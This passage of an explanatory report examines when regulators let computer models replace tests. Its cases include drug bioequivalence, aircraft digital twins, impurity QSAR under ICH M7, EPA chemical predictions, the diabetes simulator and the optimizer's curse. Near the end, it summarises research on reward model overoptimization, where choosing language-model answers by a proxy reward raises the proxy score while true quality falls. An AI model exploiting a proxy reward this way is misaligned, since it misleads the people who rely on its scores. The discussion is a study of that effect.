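The agency accepted the approach partly because bioequivalence is a comparison, so an error that affects both gels equally cancels out. The published figures allow a rough check of this. The ratio of predicted to observed total exposure was 1.77 for the original and 1.74 for the generic, so the predicted ratio between the gels was only 2 percent off. For peak level, the figures were 0.82 and 0.70, so the predicted ratio was about 15 percent too low, a large error when the usual limits for bioequivalence are 80 and 125 percent. Errors also don't cancel if the model is wrong about something that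 differs between the gels, such as the effect of thickness.

FDA also had a blood-level study and evidence that the generic had no significant difference in ingredients, a similar physical structure and an equal rate of drug release in the laboratory. FDA's *Draft Guidance on Diclofenac Sodium* (2026) now offers a route with no clinical trial in patients. This route requires the same kinds of physical comparison, plus either a blood-level study or a test on donated human skin. The guidance lists no modeling option, although companies may propose alternatives. The 2019 application seems to have contained most of what this route requires, so a similar company today could probably leave out the virtual study.

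European regulators had not reached a common position on models for generics, according to *Using mechanistic models to support development of complex generic drug products* by Manolis, García Arieta and Lindahl.

### Without a tested molecule

In all of these cases, people had already taken the drug, and most of the evidence came from them. Without that evidence, researchers could not justify the new antibody schedules. They could estimate an antibody's volume and half-life from animals, and the average concentration would still be equal on both schedules. But without an exposure-response curve from patients, they could not tell whether a trough of 24, or even 36, was enough.

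The gel would do no better. The laboratory could still show that two gels release diclofenac at the same rate, but that result is useful only because earlier trials showed that the original gel relieves pain.

Interaction predictions would still be partly possible, since a PBPK model can run entirely on laboratory measurements. *Physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) modeling and simulation in drug discovery and development* (Shaik and Khan, 2019) describes how companies use such models to predict a first human dose from preclinical data. They then test that dose in people. These models have a worse record as a basis for drug labels. Before its trial, the deuruxolitinib model would have led to a label warning about the wrong enzyme.

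A new molecule that an AI system proposes has no human data to extrapolate from. Once it has been through ordinary trials, as some such molecules have (a later section covers the results), its maker can use every method described here to justify further doses and combinations, on the same terms as for any other drug.

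## Digital twins in aviation

A digital twin is a model of one particular object, such as a single engine on a single airliner, which its operator or maker keeps up to date with data from that object. The models in the earlier sections instead predict how a type of bus, a family of seats or an average patient will behave. Airlines spent $94 billion on maintenance in 2023, about 11 percent of their expenses, according to Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*. They would like to use twins to inspect aircraft less often and keep expensive parts longer, which would require them to trust a calculation where they now rely on an inspection or a fixed replacement date.

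### What counts as a twin

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define a digital twin in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) as a virtual representation that mimics a system, makes predictions, informs decisions, and is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin." The link has to run both ways, so that data from the object change the model and the model's predictions change the object or how people use and maintain it.

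A design simulation, unlike a digital twin, is not linked to an individual aircraft. The finite-element model of a wing represents every wing built to the same drawings, and it doesn't change when one of those wings flies through a storm.

A fleet-average model uses data from service but doesn't describe any particular aircraft. In *Digital Twin-based IVHM for Predictive Maintenance*, Norcaro, Cumbo and colleagues at the manufacturer Collins Aerospace distinguish three ways to estimate a component's life: under historically average conditions, in a particular operating environment, or for one specific component in its own conditions. Only the last needs a twin. They write that current services mostly provide the other two.

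Vendors use the term more loosely. Careless (2026) interviewed three of them for a trade magazine article, *Digital Twins and Threads in Action*. Siemens described a replica that mirrors an engine through sensor data and predicts its behavior, which is close to the committee's definition. Lufthansa Technik used the term for data on each aircraft's condition, which planning software combines with other data. Dassault Systèmes sells a "virtual twin," which is supposed to go beyond a digital twin by simulating behavior, although the committee's definition of a digital twin already requires prediction. The committee heard repeatedly that publicity about digital twins exceeds the evidence that they work.

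### One update, worked through

Engineers might assume, for example, that a rivet hole in a wing's skin had a 0.5-millimeter crack when the aircraft left the factory, and that the skin could no longer carry limit load once the crack reached 32 millimeters. If the crack doubles in length every 4,000 flights in normal use, it will reach 32 millimeters after six doublings, or 24,000 flights. The manufacturer sets the first inspection at half that, 12,000 flights.

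The twin of one aircraft keeps the same assumptions, except that it uses recorded loads instead of assumed ones. Suppose this aircraft flies smooth routes and its stresses are 10 percent lower than assumed. As a rule of thumb, a crack's growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress, so this crack should grow 0.73 times as fast and double in length every 5,500 flights. It would then take 33,000 flights to reach 32 millimeters, and the first inspection could wait until 16,500 flights.

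At that inspection, the model predicts a crack of 4 millimeters, but the mechanics measure 8. Either the crack grew faster than predicted or it started out longer than assumed. The mechanics repair the hole. They find no crack at the matching hole on the other wing, but their instrument can miss cracks shorter than 4 millimeters, so the engineers assume there is one of that length.

| | The crack grew faster | The crack started longer |
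|---|---|---|
| Length at delivery | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| Flights per doubling | 4,125 | 5,500 |
| Flights to grow from 4 to 32 mm | 12,400 | 16,500 |
| Next inspection of the other hole, at half that | 6,200 | 8,250 |

One measurement is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the cautious choice is to inspect again after 6,200 flights. If the operator had relied on the twin's prediction and skipped the inspection, the first crack would have reached 32 millimeters after 24,750 to 27,500 flights, well before the predicted 33,000. The inspection came before then because it was scheduled at half the predicted life.

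### Airframes

*A Holistic Digital Twin for Service Life Extension Programs* (Gomez-Escalonilla, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) describes the Fatigue Digital Equivalent, a system at Airbus's military division, Airbus Defence and Space. It tracks between 200 and 1,200 locations on an airframe, depending on the type of aircraft, and each location has its own models of how damage starts and grows. Many older aircraft have no usable sensors, so Airbus can also estimate the loads from records of flights, flight hours and missions. Engineers can update the model for a location after inspectors check it, whether or not they find a crack.

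Airbus creates a model of the design when the type is certified. Each aircraft then gets its own copy, which changes with the aircraft's repairs, modifications and use. Airbus relies on the design-level model to comply with the formal rules, because those rules apply to the type, not to individual aircraft. It uses the individual copies to assess an aircraft's condition, to help decide whether a maintenance task can be postponed for a grace period, and to estimate how much life remains in a part. These copies therefore inform engineers' decisions but don't replace the official limits.

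The engineers reserve the name "Twin" for a later version, which will follow the Fatigue Digital Relative and the Brother. They consider current methods fully adequate only for the Equivalent and the Relative.

The US Air Force has a similar project, the Airframe Digital Twin, which aims to tailor maintenance to each airplane. According to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of the same report, significant gaps still prevent the Defense Department from adopting it. One challenge is connecting simulations at different scales, from a tiny crack to a whole wing.

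### Engines

If a spinning engine disk breaks, its fragments can tear through the airplane, so regulators set a maximum number of flight cycles (roughly, flights) for such parts. FAA guidance defines this limit as the smallest number of cycles that would start a crack of about 0.030 by 0.015 inches, less than a millimeter in either direction.

Traditionally, each flight counts as at least one cycle of a part's life. Under Rolls-Royce's alternative, direct accumulation counting, a flight may count as only a fraction of a cycle, depending on how the engine was operated. Aircraft Commerce (2019) described the method for the Trent XWB, the engine of the Airbus A350. A part with a limit of 5,000 cycles might stay in the engine for 6,000 flights if the average flight counts as 0.83 of a cycle. Finnair was already using the method. Airlines have a clear incentive to keep these parts in service longer,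 since a full set of life-limited parts for the smaller version of the engine had a list price of around $9 million.

Here an authority has granted credit, meaning that an operator can use the calculation to keep a part longer or inspect it less often. The method appears in the mandatory limits for another Rolls-Royce engine, the Trent 1000. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2024-0062* (2024) requires airlines to replace each part before it exceeds its approved limit and to make sure that the tables in the life calculator match the applicable data files. Authorities can also tighten the limits, as the FAA did in a related directive that required airlines to adopt shorter lives for certain critical parts, along with updated data files.

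The method tracks each engine's use and adjusts the replacement dates of its parts accordingly. But it lacks most of the correction in the wing example. A disk still within its approved life should not have a crack, so finding none gives little indication of whether the calculation was off by 5 or 30 percent. Rolls-Royce makes corrections for the whole fleet at once, by revising the limits or data files. The method is closer to a fleet model that tracks each engine's use than to a full digital twin, and this may have made it easier to approve.

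### When the authority has to agree

The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) defines a monitoring system as "certified for credit" if the FAA has approved its design to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices. The airline also needs its own authorization and must notify the agency at least 90 days before it intends to use the system for credit. It needs a plan for missing data, which may mean sending a technician to do the job without the system. Operators without a formal surveillance program should be able to report faults the system missed and alarms that a workshop could not confirm.

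An airline doesn't need authorization for extra tasks that it sets itself and that don't affect airworthiness. Airlines commonly act before the official alert level, for instance by removing a brake with 5 percent of its wear remaining when the manufacturer's alert is at 2 percent. In the wing example, an airline could choose to inspect the hole at 10,000 flights, but it would need approval to wait until 16,500. Norcaro and colleagues add that a company generally doesn't need to involve the authorities if it uses monitoring only to improve its operations or to design its next product.

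Credit for monitoring is limited. Since 2022, the industry's guidance on scheduled maintenance has allowed monitoring to replace a scheduled task only if the task is not safety-related, according to Norcaro and colleagues. They report that the industry is working with regulators to include safety-critical systems by 2030. The FAA also states that letting an airline run an engine longer between overhauls does not extend the life of life-limited parts.

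SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* cites one of the older precedents, the rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft, which airlines have partly met by monitoring engines from the ground. But Rajamani explains that most monitoring systems came into use because they saved money without affecting safety, so regulators had little reason to examine them. DLR's *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation* quotes a 2023 paper by the airlines' association IATA, *From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management*, as stating that regulators, operators and manufacturers still did not recognize certified credit for health management. That is too broad if it includes usage counting for engine parts, but it seems a fair description of systems meant to determine a part's actual condition.

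### Patients with a predicted placebo result

The term has also spread to clinical trials. The company Unlearn trains models on records of past patients, mostly from the placebo groups of earlier trials. The models use measurements taken before treatment to predict how each participant in a new trial would do on placebo. Unlearn's *Summary of the EMA September 2022 Qualification Opinion for PROCOVA™* (2022) calls these predictions "participant digital twins," while EMA calls them prognostic scores.

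The trial still assigns patients at random to the drug or to placebo, and the placebo group does not disappear. The score enters the analysis as one more fact about each patient, like age. If it explains some of the differences among patients, the effect of the drug stands out more clearly and the trial needs fewer people. When the score predicts equally well in both groups, the number needed is roughly

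$$n = n_0 (1 - \rho^2)$$

where $n_0$ is the number without the score and $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that needed 400 patients needs 300.

If the company plans for a correlation of 0.5 but the true correlation is 0.3, it needs 364 patients instead of 300. With only 300, its chance of detecting a real effect drops from 90 to about 84 percent. However, an ineffective drug is no more likely to look effective. Each patient's score is fixed before random assignment, so a bad score cannot favor either group.

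In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed a method that adjusts trial results for a model's prediction of each patient's outcome. EMA found it acceptable for the main analysis of randomized trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test, if the trial is large enough. A company may in principle enroll fewer patients, but it has to allow for uncertainty about the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes and keep enough patients for the trial's other purposes. It should check that correlation on data that the model was not trained on, and show an advantage over adjusting for ordinary measurements. EMA declined to qualify any general procedure for building the model, because it could not tell whether each new model would predict well.

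European regulators' statisticians were still cautious about composite scores of this kind when they met industry statisticians in May 2026. According to the minutes published by EFSPI (2026), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, the regulators had seen only a few submissions with such scores and found them problematic because they are hard to interpret. Some also doubted that trials should shrink at all, since safety and subgroup analyses need patients too. The industry statisticians asked why a score has to be interpretable if its only purpose is precision. This is a good reply on bias, because randomization protects the comparison even if nobody understands the score. The safety concern remains, since a rare side effect is harder to detect among 300 patients than among 400, however good the score is.

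These predictions are not digital twins by the National Academies' definition, because the model makes them once, before treatment, and does not update them as the patient's condition changes. Nobody can check the predictions for patients who receive the drug, because those patients never take the placebo.

### Before there is an object

In the wing example, the twin's estimate of the crack was wrong by a factor of two, which did little harm because mechanics could open the wing and look. Nobody can correct a model this way before the product is built. Engineers could make a twin of each AI-designed lattice bracket once it was flying, but the first bracket would fly on the uncorrected estimate. Airbus's twins avoid much of this problem because they start from a certified design backed by test results as well as calculations. Certification by analysis would remove some of those tests, so the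 twin would begin with a less certain estimate.

The twin also has to be corrected before the part fails. A crack that doubles every few thousand flights leaves time for several inspections, but a thin strut that buckles under one hard landing may give no warning. Even for slow damage, the National Academies' committee expects validation to continue throughout the object's life, because a worn or modified object can reach a state that nobody considered when first checking the model.

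Monitoring after release also works only if someone can measure the damage and it develops slowly enough for them to act. Neither condition is likely to hold for a solvent that a learned model picked from a million candidates. If the solvent caused cancer after 20 years, the data used to correct the model would come from people who had already been exposed.

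## Prediction with no test of the product itself

Regulators sometimes let a company skip a test because a model predicts that the product would pass. They have done this for trace impurities in medicines, new industrial chemicals, and the software that controls insulin pumps. The evidence is thinner in these cases than for the new antibody schedules or the strengthened A380 wing, because doctors had already given those antibodies to patients and Airbus had already broken a nearly identical wing.

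### Impurities in medicines

Making a drug usually takes reactive chemicals, and traces of them or their by-products can end up in the tablet. Some could cause cancer by damaging DNA. The usual check is a bacterial mutagenicity assay, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to the chemical and looks for mutations. An international guideline called M7 often lets the company predict the result instead, using QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models, which estimate a chemical's effects from its structure.

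EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) sets out the procedure. The company first looks for existing data on the impurity. If there are none, it applies two QSAR methods. One uses rules written by experts, such as a list of chemical groups known to react with DNA, and the other finds statistical patterns in past test results. If neither raises an alert, the company can conclude that the impurity is of no mutagenic concern, and M7 recommends no further testing.

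| Class | What the company knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impurity is a mutagen that causes cancer | Keeps it below a limit for that compound |
| 2 | It is a mutagen, with no data on cancer | Keeps it below a general limit |
| 3 | It has an alert and no test data | Keeps it below the general limit, or runs the bacterial assay |
| 4 | It shares its alert with the drug or a related compound, which tested negative | Treats it as an ordinary impurity |
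| 5 | It has no alert, or test data overrule the alert | Treats it as an ordinary impurity |

The general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug taken for more than ten years, or 15 parts per million in a 100-milligram daily tablet. The limit comes from animal data, extrapolated in a straight line down from the dose that gives tumors to half the animals. One 50,000th of that dose would then cause one extra cancer per 100,000 people, the risk allowed under M7 for marketed drugs.

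The limit is higher for shorter treatments: 10 micrograms a day for up to ten years, 20 for up to a year and 120 for up to a month. A lifetime at 1.5 micrograms a day adds up to 38.3 milligrams, or about 1,300 micrograms a day if spread over 30 days. Under M7's assumption that only the total dose matters, that daily dose would be acceptable for a month, so the one-month limit of 120 has roughly a tenfold margin.

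However, these limits don't apply to an impurity that both methods have cleared. If such an impurity makes up 0.1 percent of the 100-milligram tablet, patients swallow 100 micrograms of it a day, 67 times the general limit. If it is in fact a mutagen, the straight-line extrapolation gives a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,500. M7 describes this kind of extrapolation as very conservative, and more than one person in three gets cancer anyway, so a wrong clearance would probably add little to any one patient's risk. Among a million lifelong users, though, the same extrapolation gives 670 extra cancers.

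The arithmetic would be too optimistic for a few very potent groups of chemicals, including the N-nitroso compounds, which need much lower limits under M7. These groups have distinctive structures, so a rule-based method should rarely miss them.

M7 sets no maximum error rate for the models. Under M7, they should follow the validation principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which include a defined domain of applicability. Using two methods helps more when they miss different chemicals. If each misses 20 of every 100 mutagens, 4 get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 20 when their misses coincide. The methods work differently, but both rely on knowledge from past tests, so some overlap is likely, especially for unusual structures. An expert can also review the result and dismiss an alert, which may correct a false alarm or let a mutagen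 through, depending on the expert's judgment.

M7 predictions are easier to check than those of most models in earlier sections, because M7 predicts the result of a simple laboratory test. Anyone who doubts a prediction can run the test, and a negative result overrules the alert.

### New industrial chemicals

Companies that notify EPA of a new chemical have to submit only the test data they already have, so EPA predicts the chemical's effects from its structure, partly by looking for similar chemicals with test results. Danish EPA's *Environmental Project no. 636* (2001) estimated that about 90 percent of chemical substances in general had few or no results from animal tests or similar studies.

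The most direct check of these predictions dates from the early 1990s, when European law required a set of laboratory tests for each new chemical sold in quantities above a tonne a year. In a joint project with the European Community, EPA specialists made predictions for 144 of these chemicals and compared them with the test results (EPA, 1993).

For mutagenicity, the property that matters in M7, predictions and tests disagreed on 21 of the 144 chemicals, which is 85 percent agreement. EPA attributed 12 of the disagreements to the tests, because laboratories had used assays known to be insensitive to those classes of chemical. Counting these as agreements raises the figure to 94 percent. EPA had some interest in faulting the tests because it had made the predictions, but the European side also thought that the tests' apparent false negatives needed attention. Six chemicals were more worrying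 because they tested positive after EPA had predicted low concern. They had no structural features that suggested a mutagen, and EPA had no data on similar chemicals.

Agreement rates can also flatter a model when most chemicals are harmless. The counts EPA gives for four other effects allow a comparison with a "model" that calls every chemical harmless:

| Effect | Agreement with tests | Agreement if every chemical is called harmless | Harmful chemicals missed by EPA |
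|---|---|---|---|
| Skin irritation | 82 percent | 85 percent | 8 of 22 |
| Eye irritation | 78 percent | 73 percent | 13 of 39 |
| Skin sensitization (allergy) | 84 percent | 80 percent | 19 of 28 |
| Poisoning by a single oral dose | 85 percent | 85 percent | 18 of 21 |

Six of the eight missed skin irritants were corrosive. EPA did not normally predict these effects, but did so for the project. Its reviews concentrated on long-term harm, where its predictions had mixed results. For general toxicity over 28 days of repeated doses, EPA's level of concern matched the tests for 57 percent of the chemicals. It was too low for 30 percent, though often by only one step on a five-step scale. EPA did much better on poisoning of fish, where 82 percent of its predictions agreed with the tests.

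The tests had gaps too. For 66 chemicals, EPA's specialists suspected effects that the European tests did not cover, such as cancer or harm to a developing fetus. The study could not show whether these suspicions were right, but the European side called the number "a considerable source of disquiet."

Each side kept its own system. EPA concluded that its predictions were good at picking out chemicals that needed more scrutiny, but less good at identifying the type and severity of harm. The Europeans kept most of their tests for two reasons. Experts who had worked together for years at one agency could make such predictions, but 12 national authorities could not be expected to make them consistently. European controls also depended on sorting chemicals into danger categories. The Europeans were willing to consider letting a prediction put a chemical into a category, as long as no prediction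 could keep one out.

That rule is the reverse of M7, where a prediction can clear an impurity. Denmark later applied a similar rule. The Danish EPA's *The Advisory list for self-classification of dangerous substances* flagged 5,742 chemicals as probable mutagens, generally because at least two models predicted they were mutagenic. Requiring two positive results reduces false alarms but misses more mutagens, so a chemical's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe. Under M7, by contrast, an alert from either method prevents automatic clearance.

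American law has become stricter since the study. In 1993, if EPA had not imposed controls or tests on a new chemical by the time manufacture began, it lost its powers over new chemicals and had to use others that were much harder to exercise. Manufacturers now have to wait for EPA's finding before they start. But EPA can still find that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk when much of the evidence is a prediction, and nothing then guarantees that anyone will test it.

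### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin and have to take it. A closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, gives it automatically. A sensor measures the person's blood sugar, a control algorithm decides how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can make the person unconscious, so developers used to test new algorithms on animals first.

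In 2008, FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a recent review, the simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its makers created them by sampling the model's parameters from the range of values found in people with the disease. Each patient digests meals and uses up sugar and insulin at its own rate. The simulated sensor reads the blood sugar with some error, the real algorithm sets a dose, the simulated pump delivers it imperfectly, and the model calculates the next blood sugar level.

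The simulator can run a day of treatment in less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, which also warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. Developers can use the simulator to eliminate bad algorithms and to try extreme situations, such as the sensor dropping out or a patient eating without telling the system.

FDA let developers skip only the animal study. Human studies still followed, and *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes evaluation in a controlled laboratory setting as essential before patients use a system at home.

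The first simulator underestimated low blood sugar, the main danger of too much insulin, until a revision in 2013, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. The 2008 and 2013 versions also gave the same blood sugar curve for a meal whether it was eaten at breakfast or dinner, although the body's response to insulin changes over the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version corrected this. The simulator also left out exercise, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* pointed out. A developer whose algorithm did well in the simulator in 2008 could have missed all three problems, but researchers watching volunteers in a laboratory can measure low blood sugar within minutes and treat it with sugar.

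Researchers now use the same simulator to evaluate controllers that an AI system has learned. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested one on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children, and treats simulation as a step before human research.

### The move away from animal tests

In 2022, Congress extended this kind of substitution to drugs in general with the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which explicitly allows companies to support a first human trial with cell-based tests, computer models and other alternatives to animal studies. According to the campaign group Species Unite, the act ended a federal animal-testing requirement dating from 1938. Companies may still use animals, and the FDA may still find the evidence inadequate without them.

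FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, because animals often react to human antibodies in ways that people do not. A typical antibody program uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each. The total, up to about $7 million, is about 1 percent of FDA's estimate of $650 million to $750 million to develop an antibody, so companies would probably gain more from the time saved than from the money saved on animals. The roadmap also proposes pilot cases in which FDA waives an animal study and then follows the drug through its clinical trials to check that safety has not suffered.

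So far the changes are more modest than the goal. In December 2025, FDA proposed that a three-month primate study plus an assessment of the other evidence could replace the usual six-month study for many antibodies, with no primates at all in some cases. That month it also qualified its first AI tool for drug development, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients and doesn't replace an animal test. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance on validating alternative methods, which starts from the context of use, as M15 does. On September 21, FDA (2026) replaced terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests," and said this did not change the standard of evidence.

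Congress may require FDA to fully implement the 2022 law. The Senate passed a bill to do this, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, in December 2025, and the House passed its own version in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the same text.

Many alternatives to animal testing are also physical tests. A liver-on-a-chip, for example, is a small device containing living human liver cells, which a laboratory must expose to the actual drug. Of the methods that companies submitted to FDA over 15 years, 49 percent were computer models and 44 percent were laboratory tests outside the body, according to FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). Validated alternatives exist for mutagenic impurities and skin sensitization, but not for chronic toxicity or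 harm to a developing fetus, according to the same report.

### Can a weak model beat a weak test?

Supporters of the change argue that a model only has to predict better than animal tests do. The FDA points out that more than 90 percent of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved. That figure makes animal studies look worse than they are, because many of those drugs failed because they did not work, which a toxicity study isn't meant to detect. It also leaves out the drugs that animal studies stopped, some of which would have hurt people.

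The best-known failure is TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received it, and all had a life-threatening immune reaction. FDA says tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions, but the title of the paper it cites on TGN1412 calls whole-blood tests "poorly predictive" for this case. Other tests on human cells may do better, but the failure of the monkey tests does not by itself show that a replacement would have caught the problem.

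A test can be worth keeping even when a model outperforms it. Suppose an animal study catches 60 of every 100 drugs that would harm people, and a model catches 70. The model alone lets 30 through. Using both would let 12 through if their misses were unrelated. Dropping the animal study therefore needs another justification, such as the animals' suffering, the delay, or the good drugs that animal studies wrongly reject. FDA's roadmap suggests that aspirin might never have passed animal testing. The case for dropping a test is strongest when the test adds little to the existing evidence, which is roughly FDA's reasoning about months four to six of the antibody studies.

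The quality of the test is also only one of the things that made skipping it tolerable:

| | Drug impurity | New chemical in the US | Insulin algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the prediction is wrong | Probably a small rise in cancer risk | Anything from a rash to cancer, in workers or the public | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| Default when in doubt | Limit the impurity or test it | Restrict the chemical, and possibly require tests | Improve the algorithm before trying it on people |
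| Later testing in humans | None that would reveal a small cancer risk | None | Supervised studies before home use |
| Test that the prediction replaces | A simple assay that can overrule an alert | Often none | Animal trials |

Errors in the insulin simulator were tolerable because harm appeared quickly and people were watching for it. Predictions under M7 lack that safeguard, but the dose is tiny and the assay being predicted is well understood. New chemicals have the weakest protection, since exposure can be large and no trial follows. The 1993 study supports the usual defense of EPA's predictions, that they are better than nothing. That is a good reason to make predictions but not to leave a widely used chemical untested.

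An AI system that searches for solvents may well propose molecules unlike any that laboratories have tested. EPA missed six mutagens in that situation, and in 1993 it concluded from those misses that it should consider requiring a mutagenicity test when similar chemicals have no data and people's exposure would be moderate or higher.

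## Selection by the model

Companies invented the chemicals in EPA's 1993 study for their own reasons, and EPA made its predictions afterward. In contrast, a search picked the solvent from the first section out of a million candidates because a learned model's predictions for it looked good. Such a search favors candidates whose predictions are too favorable, so a model can be accurate on ordinary candidates and still be badly wrong about the one the search picks.

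### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose someone chooses among three equally good candidates using predictions whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest will be 0.85 too high on average.

The effect is weaker if the candidates' true values differ, because the best one then tends to be chosen on merit. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 if they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

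An AI search covers far more than three candidates. Suppose the true quality $q$ of 1,000 candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model predicts $p = q + e$, where the error $e$ has the same distribution and is independent of $q$. The variances add, so $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

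The formula for its true quality appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022):

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid p] = p \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. They are equal in this example, so the expected quality is half the predicted score of 4.6, or 2.3. A candidate can score high because it is good or because the error is in its favor, and when the two vary equally, each contributes half the score on average.

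This model would look respectable in an ordinary validation, because its predictions for randomly chosen candidates have a correlation of 0.71 with the true values and a typical error of 1. The winner's error is 2.3, and only about one in 90 random candidates has a larger one.

Picking the winner is still sensible, since a quality of 2.3 beats about 99 percent of the candidates. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the decision isn't bad but the estimate of its value is too optimistic. That matters less to a chemist who only wants to know which molecule to make next than to a regulator who has been told the quality is 4.6.

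### More candidates, larger errors and rare errors

The same arithmetic gives the winner's average scores in other searches. Model error is relative to the spread in true quality.

| Candidates | Model error | Predicted score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | Equal | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Equal | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | Half as large | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | Twice as large | 7.2 | 1.4 |

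Searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 finds a better one, but it also makes the error in the top candidate's score 50% larger. A less accurate model finds a worse candidate and gives it a higher score, so a company that compared two models by their best scores would choose the less accurate one.

These figures assume normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large, whereas heavy-tailed errors occasionally are. Suppose the model also has a bug that adds 100 to the score of one candidate in 10,000. A search of 1,000 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one affected candidate. A search of 100,000 will include about ten, and one of them will have the highest score. Its true quality will average about 1, compared with 3.1 if the model had no bug. A validation on 100 random candidates would miss the bug 99 percent of the time.

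*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results about how the average true quality of selected candidates changes as the predicted score required for selection rises. If the prediction error has a much heavier tail than the quality, the average quality eventually falls back to that of unselected candidates. If the error has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality keeps rising. Both results require error and quality to be independent, which the researchers say seems not to hold in practice.

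Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use it to select good answers. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and took the one that the small model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose and then fell. Under the formula above it could only rise, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than simple independent noise was involved. More training data and larger reward models reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

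Drug discovery has a similar problem. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein, and chemists run them on libraries of billions of molecules. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) found that as libraries grow, more of the top-ranked molecules can be ones that score well only because of errors in the scoring function. But in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), a search of 1.7 billion molecules had twice the laboratory hit rate of a search of 99 million, though the researchers tested 1,521 molecules from the larger search and only 44 from the smaller.

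The standard correction is to shrink each prediction toward the average, with less reliable predictions shrunk more. In the example, this halves the score. The correction needs a good estimate of how large the errors are, which a company with many past cases can get. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version reduced bias on real data at Meta. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing what to fund, argues that such corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. This objection seems right for the solvent, because nobody knows how large the model's toxicity errors are for unfamiliar chemicals.

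### Designs pushed to a limit

The optimizer's curse requires a choice among several candidates, but a search can also go wrong with a single design. Suppose an optimizer makes the lattice bracket lighter by thinning its struts, and stops when the predicted strength equals the required strength. Stopping earlier would leave the bracket heavier, and *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) notes that the best solution usually lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow. If the model is as likely to overestimate strength as to underestimate it, the bracket has an even chance of being too weak.

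*Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (Sapin, Cousin and colleagues, 2026), a study with Airbus, found almost exactly this. The researchers designed a pair of communications satellites to maximize the working life of one of them. The optimizer pushed that satellite to its limits on time to reach orbit and propellant carried. The researchers then varied 18 uncertain quantities, such as thruster efficiency, and counted how often the design broke each limit. They also repeated the optimization with safety margins measured in standard deviations.

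| Method | Breaks time limit | Breaks propellant limit | Life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50 percent | 50 percent | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 | 18 percent | 16 percent | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 | 1.5 percent | 1.9 percent | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 | 0 | 0.01 percent | 19.41 |
| Optimizer limits the chance of failure | 0 | 0.3 percent | 20.09 |

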